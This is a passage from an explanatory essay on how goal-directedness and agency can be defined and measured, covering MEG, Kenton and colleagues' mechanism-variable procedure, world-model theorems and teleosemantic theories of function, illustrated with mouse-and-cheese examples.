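They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They used a much simpler prior here, in which the only candidate goals were to reach one of the balloons, with equal weight on each. A device chose its next move based on its last move and what was in the square ahead. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are over 10^14 possible rules, even counting only those without randomness.

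The results below are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means the description predicts the path better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
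| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to the balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gives nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule is unlikely to get there. For the path where the goal changes, Orseau and colleagues had to let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. An agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14, which is worse than a device's score.

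I think the wall-follower result shows less than it seems to. Keeping away from walls wasn't among the four goals, so the result shows only that an attempt to reach a balloon explains the path badly. One might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues reply that "turn right at a wall" is a simple rule that needs no purpose, which is plausible but not tested by this result.

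The random path shows another limit: Bayes' rule only compares the two descriptions, so it can favour one even when both predict poorly. Here it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but a model that gave each move a one-in-four chance would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description.

### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

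The mouse from earlier goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.6. To measure how well "it wants the cheese" predicts the mouse's moves, MacDermott and colleagues make one prediction for each level of success that a mouse could have. If they assumed instead that anything with a goal pursues it perfectly, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis.

Many policies can have the same expected utility. Another mouse could also get 0.6 by always reaching cheese on the left and reaching cheese on the right 60% of the time. But wanting cheese gives us no reason to expect a mouse to do better on one side than the other. So for each attainable expected utility, the method uses the policy with the highest *entropy*, i.e. the most random one that does that well. (Entropy here is the average of minus the log of the probability that the policy gives to the action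 taken.) For an expected utility of 0.6, this policy goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

With a single decision, these most random policies all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of doing d after seeing s, and the sum runs over the available actions. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more reliably, and if β is negative it favours the worst. Unlike an ε-greedy policy, this one makes mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

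We then ask how well each of these policies predicts the system. The measure of accuracy is the average log of the probability that it gives to what the system actually does. We take the most accurate one and subtract the accuracy of guessing uniformly among the n actions:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S)] − log(1/n)

For the mouse, going towards the cheese has utility 1 and going away has utility −1. The model therefore predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), or 1 / (1 + e^−2β). The best prediction for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time is 0.8. Setting the two equal gives e^2β = 4, so β = log 2.

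The accuracy of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is about −0.50. Predicting 0.9 instead would give about −0.54. Guessing evenly between the two actions gives log ½, or about −0.69. So the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best β is infinite. The model then predicts every move with certainty, so its accuracy is log 1 = 0 and the score is 0.69. (This is also log 2, but it has nothing to do with the β of the other mouse. It comes from there being two actions.)

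These numbers measure the strength of the evidence that a mouse is seeking the cheese rather than moving at random. Each move by the perfect mouse is twice as likely if it is seeking the cheese, so ten moves give odds of 1,024 to 1. Ten typical moves by the other mouse give odds of only about 7 to 1.

If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but supposing that it wants the cheese doesn't help to predict it. Zero seems like the right score, and we couldn't have got it just by measuring how regular the mouse's behaviour is.

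### What follows from the definition

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. If we double the utilities, halving β gives the same policy, so the set of predictions is the same. If we fixed β at 1, the score would change. Predictions of the perfect mouse's moves would have an accuracy of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem to want cheese more just because we had changed the units.

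Since the multiplier can be negative, a policy that minimises a utility can score as high as one that maximises it. The perfect mouse, the mouse that runs the wrong way because it sees the cheese in a mirror, and a mouse that hates cheese all score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and that always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. They also point out that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than random. That would distinguish the mouse that hates cheese from the perfect mouse, but it would also give a negative score to the mouse misled by the mirror, even though that mouse wants the cheese.

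The score is never negative, because uniform guessing is always among the allowed predictions. Its maximum is the log of the number of actions, summed over all the decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the unique best policy or the unique worst one. Because the maximum depends on the size of the task, raw scores aren't comparable between tasks of different sizes. A perfect choice between two options scores 0.69, while one among four scores 1.39.

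The proof that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect is short. If no action changes the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies chooses every action with equal probability, so the best prediction is no better than chance.

Another theorem says that if a system affects a target only through an intermediate state, and we allow any utility function over either of them, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. For example, if a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing which square it ends up in, it will look at least as directed towards reaching a particular square as towards eating. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because we needn't look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But it also means that we can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants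 to be in that square for its own sake.

### The cliff

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without going over the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it meant to go. The agent receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

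The first experiment scored ε-greedy policies with different rates of random action (ε). Each policy was scored against the true reward and against the utility function over squares that best predicted its behaviour, among those a small neural network could find. With ε at 0.1, the scores were 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With ε at 0.5, they were 0.20 and 2.9. At 0.9, both were below 0.1.

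The scores fell as the policies became more random, as one would hope. But 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that picks the best action nine times out of ten, given that an optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because of MEG's choice model, in which mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff by mistake as to take a harmless detour, so its occasional steps off the cliff count as strong evidence that it doesn't care much about the reward.

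In the second experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares, and measured the optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, though it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is trying to do the task. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the true utility function does.

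This is a slightly uncomfortable result. The agent was optimal for a goal of four squares, and the measure says it looks more like an agent that wants a few of them. From its behaviour alone, that may well be the best guess. (For the one-square goal, the search should have found a utility at least as good as the true reward. It came out lower because the search can get stuck, so its results are only lower bounds.)

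### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) presents three cases against MEG as part of a wider argument that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

In one example, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but there isn't any in the grid. No policy does better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, since every system would count as directed towards whatever it can't affect. The mouse's score is zero, which seems to contradict this, but they answer that zero is also the highest score available here, so it shows only that all behaviour is *equally* directed towards the cheese.

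MacDermott and colleagues have a reply to this in their discussion of limitations. They say we should read MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, zero is correct if no cheese ever appears, because we can't tell from the mouse's movements whether it wants any.

But this reply doesn't handle Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, a case we would like to get right. We could try averaging the score over days with and without food. Suppose cheese appears on one day in a hundred, and the mouse always runs to it. Its average score is then about 0.007, compared with 0.69 for an identical mouse that finds cheese every day. So the score depends partly on how often the mouse gets a chance to show what it wants. This is fine for a measure of evidence, but not for a measure of how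 much the mouse wants cheese.

The second case replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about things a system can't affect may already cover this case, and it does if the stone's "choices" change nothing.

However, we could also describe the stone as able to move left, move right or stay put, with a utility of 1 for remaining in the middle. It always stays put, so it gets the maximum score of log 3, or about 1.10. Dennett ruled out his lectern, which also stays put, because we already knew what it would do, but MEG compares a prediction with chance and not with what we already knew. A river that always takes the lower of two courses would score 0.69 for reaching low ground, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues can answer this problem, since "stay put" is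 about as simple as a device can be. MacDermott and colleagues only claim to measure the evidence for a goal over pure randomness, so a high score isn't enough to show that we should describe something as having a goal.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem covers this case depends on how we set up the model, because the mouse's moves might lead to different states with the same utility. I don't think this matters much. The graph may contain an arrow from the move to the outcome, but the proof only requires every policy to have the same expected utility. If all that counts is falling into the black hole, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is zero. If the route also counts, a mouse that always goes in from the left can get a positive score, but for a different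 utility function. The case does show that a system may want something and get it every time without our being able to tell that it wants it. A skydiver, for example, will reach the ground whether or not he still wants to.

MEG has a more serious problem in the earlier case where the cheese has always been on the left. There, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, as much as one that is really following the cheese. If we start putting the cheese on either side at random, the first mouse's score drops to zero, although its policy hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the circumstances that actually arise. They suggest that checking whether the predictions still hold when someone intervenes to change those circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

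## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

A mouse that follows the cheese and a mouse that always goes left behave identically until someone moves the cheese from the left to the right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this sort of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

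A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider.

Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does. The rock is perhaps not the best example, since it is so easy to describe as a device, but the criticism does apply to the two mice. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a single choice between two options takes hardly any space to describe, so mentioning a goal can't make the description much shorter.

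The requirement that the firm find out is important. The man who mistook poison for water would have put the glass down if he had known what was in it, so he counts as an agent even though he drank it. But this requirement seems to reintroduce beliefs, which Stalnaker had trouble defining.

### Graphs that include the rules

Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for every ordinary variable in a causal model. The mechanism variable represents the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value, and an arrow runs from the mechanism variable to the ordinary one. For a mouse's move, the mechanism variable is the mouse's policy.

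Causal modellers usually assume that changing one rule leaves the others alone. The rule by which altitude affects air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. But a firm's pricing policy changes when customers start responding to prices differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows from one mechanism variable to another, and use these arrows to find agents.

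We can do two kinds of experiment. If we pick up the mouse and put it on the left, we set an ordinary variable for one trial, and the mouse's policy doesn't change. If we make the floor icier and keep it that way for many trials, we change a mechanism, and the mouse has time to learn. Once its behaviour settles, we record its new policy.

This lets us say that the mouse "knows" about the ice without a theory of belief, because it has had enough trials on the new floor to adjust. The method is harder to apply to choices that people make only once. For example, a man can't learn by repeated trials that his glass contains poison. We could tell him, but then we would be assuming that he understands and believes us.

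### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. X is the side where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. This mouse can't see the cheese before it moves, unlike the mouse in the earlier examples.

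The arrows run from D to X and from X to U. The mechanism for X is how slippery the floor is. The mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, because that determines how often a mouse on the right gets the cheese.

Let p be the probability that the mouse doesn't slip, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

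P(cheese | choose right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With the original numbers, this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows what happens when we change the ice, the cheese, or both.

| p (doesn't slip) | q (cheese on right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
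| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

On the slipperier floor, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so it does best by aiming away from the cheese. If we leave the floor unchanged and put the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse should go left. If we make both changes, they cancel out and the mouse should go right again.

The advantage of choosing right over choosing left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice changes only when p or q crosses one half. If we made the floor a little more slippery, with p at 0.6, even a perfectly rational mouse would keep going right. We might then wrongly conclude that the ice made no difference to it. So a system's failure to adapt is good evidence against agency only if we have tried large enough changes.

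### Labelling decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents works as follows:

1. Choose two variables, either of which may be a mechanism. Hold everything else fixed, vary one of them, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
2. Take each arrow between two mechanisms, such as the one from the slipperiness of the floor to the mouse's policy. Stop the ordinary variable at the start of the arrow (here, the mouse's position) from affecting anything else. See whether the policy still responds to the floor.
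3. Restore that link, and stop the ordinary variable at the end of the arrow (here, the mouse's choice) from affecting anything. See again whether the policy responds.
4. Call the arrow *terminal* if the response survives step 2 but disappears in step 3. Label the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a utility, and the one at the end a decision.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

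Step 2 separates what an agent cares about for its own sake from what it cares about only as a means. If the mouse got cheese equally often wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice. So the arrow from the ice's slipperiness to the mouse's policy isn't terminal, and its position isn't a utility.

The arrow from the cheese's usual place to the policy passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so step 2 has nothing to cut. If we then make the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse stops adjusting to where the cheese is. The procedure therefore labels D as a decision and U as a utility.

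Step 3 also excludes rivers, which may seem to adapt because their courses depend on the terrain. If pipes carried the water from every valley to the same lake, a river would still run into the lowest valley, even though its course no longer affected where the water ended up.

The labels don't show what the agent wants to happen to the variable it cares about. A mouse that hates cheese would respond to the same changes with the opposite choices, but we would draw the same graph. We have to look at the policy to tell whether a mouse likes or hates cheese.

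Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct graph under several assumptions. Agents must always choose optimally and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any rule. They also assume that only decisions have terminal arrows leading to their mechanisms. This last assumption rules out false positives, so the theorem doesn't show that everything that adapts in this way is making a decision.

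Another assumption excludes agents that share a utility. If a robot helps a person and both want the same outcome, the procedure treats them as a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent altogether. Suppose one firm's choice directly affects only its rival's profit, while the rival's choice affects the profits of both. The first firm might adopt a policy purely to influence the rival's policy, but the procedure would label the first firm's choice a chance event.

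Despite these limits, mechanism variables can reveal influence that an ordinary graph does not show. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to a user. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. In the ordinary graph, no arrow leads from the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks. But if engineers build the model from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and hence the system's policy. The system then adapts to how its recommendations change people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

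### The thermostat and its designer

Levine's thermostat doesn't adapt when someone wires it to an air conditioner, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designer had known it would control an air conditioner, she would have built it to switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that produced it is therefore an agent.

Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards, the agent is the training process. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, the rule the program uses to choose actions. Once training ends, the policy is fixed and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. A person can adapt to many such changes without being redesigned, so she counts as an agent on her own.

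They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also correctly implies that the refrigerator's goal is to cool the cabinet, not to warm the kitchen. The designers would change the machine if pumping heat into the room stopped cooling the cabinet, but not if it only stopped warming the kitchen.

Under this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on more than the system itself. A rock that the current washed into a pipe isn't an agent, while an identical rock that a plumber chose to fit the pipe is part of one. One might reasonably say that the goal in the second case belongs to the plumber and that the rock is just her tool. If we include the plumber in the system, the system is an agent by this definition, but the definition gives no rule for deciding whether to include her.

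### What counts as a policy?

Ryan Carey raised a more general problem in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarizes the paper. The definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but the variables in a physical system don't come already sorted. Carey asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

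He also noted that an action can't cause the policy that produced it, so the policy must respond to something earlier that represents the action's effects, such as a memory of previous trials. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

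Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated games give a natural way to sort the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. The mechanisms are the rules that carry over from round to round, and the ordinary variables are what happens in a single round. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first, and the first reward depends on the reward rule. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the reward rule to the second-round policy. We then treat the reward rule as one variable covering both rounds.

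That answer works well for a mouse in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when a trial begins and ends. Everitt treated the reflex as he had treated the thermostat. He said it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He treated the ant the same way, but said he wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency. Until someone develops that notion, we can call almost any useful trait of an organism a decision by going back far enough in its history.

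Everitt added that he saw the main value of the work as clarifying concepts, and that it hardly mattered whether there was a practical algorithm. Carey had already granted that it brought some conceptual clarity, while thinking that it mostly showed how hard agents are to identify. So they disagree less about the definition than about how much it achieves. (Which variables to include at all is a separate problem, and it too affects what counts as a decision.)

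Another limitation is that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, because it draws an arrow if *any* of the changes it tries makes a difference. A thermostat could have an extra circuit that reversed its output whenever the room moved away from the set temperature. It would then adapt to being wired to a cooler, and so would count as an agent in its own right, just as a person does, although it could adapt to almost nothing else. MEG gives degrees, but only for the circumstances that actually arise.

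### What an agent must know to adapt well

An agent can change its policy when its actions have different effects, but changing it for the better is harder. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent needs to know to keep doing well when someone changes its environment.

In this setting, an agent makes one decision with a known utility function. Someone may intervene on any variable in its environment by replacing the variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or the opposite value. They may also hide some of what the agent observes, or choose between interventions at random with given probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or random mixture is in force. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in the changed environment.

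Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If it has a small regret δ, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The result holds for "almost all" environments, the exceptions being a few finely balanced ones in which a variable can change without affecting any expected utility. Richens and Everitt also exclude tasks in which one policy is best whatever the environment is like, since these require no knowledge of it.

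The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse on a dry floor can't see the cheese, and we want to work out the probability q that the cheese is on the right. With probability α we leave the cheese alone, and otherwise we put it on the left. The cheese is now on the right with probability αq, so a mouse with no regret goes right when αq is more than 1/2. If the mouse switches from left to right as α passes 5/9, then 5/9 × q = 1/2, so q is 0.9. Richens and Everitt recover the whole model by repeating this with different mixtures of interventions, including the relations between variables that the agent never observes.

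They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If she can make good decisions there without trial and error, she must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each intervention. So, for tasks of this kind, adapting well is equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

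The theorem doesn't cover the mouse on the ice because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. The mouse's choice changes its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proofs and expected that they could drop it. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses the case where it doesn't hold.

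### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion result for a fixed environment and varying goals. The agent sees the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another. It receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, or a set of alternatives of which the agent has to achieve only one. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

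Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose the icy mouse returns to the middle after each move, and we want to know how often it slips. We give it two alternatives. It can go left once and then slip no more than r times in 100 attempts to go right, or it can go right once and then slip more than r times. A competent mouse will pick the more likely alternative, so we can tell which one that is from its first move. If it slips a quarter of the time, it will switch from the second alternative to the first as we raise r past about 25.

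With P = 0.75 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.06 if the agent can handle 101 sub-goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one gives the same accuracy if it can handle 1,001 sub-goals. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with 101 sub-goals is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent need not know even roughly how rare the event is.

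An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step doesn't need to know these probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probability in question is, so nobody could work it out from the policy.

One experiment tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agent had learned to handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments.

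Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A sailor who knows how air pressure and his barometer's reading change together can plan many different voyages without knowing which causes which. But if someone jams the barometer's needle, he needs to know that the pressure causes the reading and not the reverse.

### What the theorems leave open about goals

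We can't learn what an agent wants from either result. Richens and Everitt assume that we already know its utility function, and what we infer from its choices depends on that function. In the example of the mouse in the dark, we assumed that cheese was equally valuable on either side. If the mouse valued cheese on the right twice as much, it would switch when αq reached one third instead of one half. A switch at α = 5/9 would then mean that q was 0.6 instead of 0.9. In the companion theorem, someone gives the agent each goal, so we learn nothing about which goal it would pursue on its own.

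Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as one side of a triangle. Planning takes a model of the environment and a goal, and produces a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a policy and a model, and tries to infer the goal. Their theorem takes a policy and a goal, and produces the model. Someone who has only the policy must infer both the goal and the model, as in the umbrella example, and Levine notes that this problem has no solution without further assumptions.

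The theorems show that the policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model or has anything resembling it in its head. Because the agents do well in the real world, the model is of the real world, so the theorems wouldn't help with the man who dances to bring rain. However, Richens and colleagues show that if we assume an agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. To apply this to the man, we would still have to know that he was trying to bring rain.

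### Groups as agents

People say that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a strategy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent. The group may have no leader, as in a school of fish avoiding a predator, and its members may want different things, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

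The main example, from Kenton and colleagues, is an *actor-critic* system, in which an actor chooses an action and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic's utility is higher the closer its prediction is to the actual reward. Neither is trying to get the actual reward. If we change how actions lead to reward but hold the critic's policy fixed, the actor doesn't adapt. If we let both adapt, the critic learns to predict the new rewards, the actor uses those predictions to choose its actions, and the pair pursues the actual reward as if it were one agent.

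Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler graph, with one agent whose utility is the reward, also described this system accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues say that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this, and supply one using *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a simple model that lumps variables together still captures the causal relationships in a detailed one. The one-agent model passes this test, so the actor and critic form a collective agent.

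Their definition of an agent makes the goal explicit. It starts with a utility function and a standard of rationality, which specifies the policies that an agent with that utility function could choose, given all the other rules in the model. The usual standard is that the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. A mechanism counts as an agent, relative to that utility function and standard, if it always follows one of the permitted policies. This distinguishes an agent that wants more bicycles to exist from one that wants fewer.

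The definition also makes everything an agent with respect to a utility function that is the same for every outcome, since every policy is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but say that such a description yields no useful predictions. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition excludes the rock in the pipe but, as stated, not something that changes its behaviour erratically, which would still be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. So we learn little from knowing that a group is an agent unless we also know which utility function it is supposed to have.

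Whether a group counts as a collective agent can also depend on the standard of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues show that some groups don't qualify if each policy must be the best response to the others, but do under a different standard. They also treat collective agency as a matter of degree, using the framework to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a single agent.

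## Purposes fixed by past selection or by survival

Everitt called a reflex a decision by evolution because of what would have happened in a different world. Many philosophers of biology look instead at what actually happened. On their view, an effect is a thing's purpose if effects of that kind explain why the thing exists.

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. But animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, and the noise did nothing to help. Natural selection favoured hearts *for* pumping, and the noise was a side effect.

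Larry Wright gave this idea its best-known form in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his analysis says that the function of X is Z if X's presence results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. Wright meant this to cover artefacts too. A refrigerator cools the milk and warms the room, but its function is cooling because that is why it is in the kitchen. Similarly, holding up spectacles is not the function of noses, because it is not why people have them.

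Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current run through him, which in turn keeps him gripping the pole. By the formula, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright later accepted this objection and added that the effect must be a benefit. Most of his successors require instead that the thing be there because of some process of selection.

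The formula also seems to rule out malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump doesn't cause pumping, so it would have no function to fail at. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) avoids this problem with a definition from her 1984 book that depends only on a thing's history. Roughly, a thing has F as a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. A diseased heart descends from hearts that pumped, so its function is still to pump. Likewise, a faulty can opener's function is to open cans, even if it can't open one.

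Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On Cummins's account, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but Millikan says they have no purpose. His account also requires a part to be able to perform its function, which the diseased heart cannot do.

A new thing can get a function from whatever produced it. An octopus has mechanisms that change its skin pattern to match its surroundings. A particular pattern may never have occurred before, but its function is to hide the octopus in its current surroundings. Millikan needs this part of the definition because people have thoughts and intentions that nobody had before.

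### From functions to contents

Fred Dretske used functions to explain how a state can be wrong. He started with a strict definition of indication: a state indicates a condition only if, given the state, the condition is certain to hold. A false indication is therefore impossible. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the sound would no longer indicate that a person was there.

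Dretske's solution, developed in several works including a 1988 book, was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. It gets this function when selection or learning recruits it to cause some movement because of what it indicates. A state with this function misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate.

He tested this against the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the low-oxygen sediment was. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, in which case they misrepresented nothing.

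In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature's states have definite contents only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. By 1988 he thought a state could have content without learning, but he still required learning for content that explains behaviour. On that view, an animal's own past matters as well as its species' past.

Millikan explains what a signal means by starting from whatever *uses* it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, named after the family of theories on which content depends on such functions, explains her approach with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. On her account, each call means that they are in circumstances where their response to it helps them survive.

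The signal needn't be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. (Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for.)

Most of this work concerns states like beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out, but David Papineau begins with desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour the ability to form it. Hunger is a desire for food because it got our ancestors to eat. If hunger and a belief together send someone to the refrigerator, the belief is that there is food in it, because otherwise going there won't satisfy the desire. Success semantics can then identify desires without relying on beliefs, as Whyte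 wanted.

Defining purposes by past selection also gives a good answer to Scheffler's question about why a cat crouching at a mousehole is after a mouse rather than a bowl of cream. Cats crouch at mouseholes because doing so caught mice in the past, so the cat is after a mouse even if the hole is empty. The cat would also have gone for cream, but cream played no part in the history of crouching at holes.

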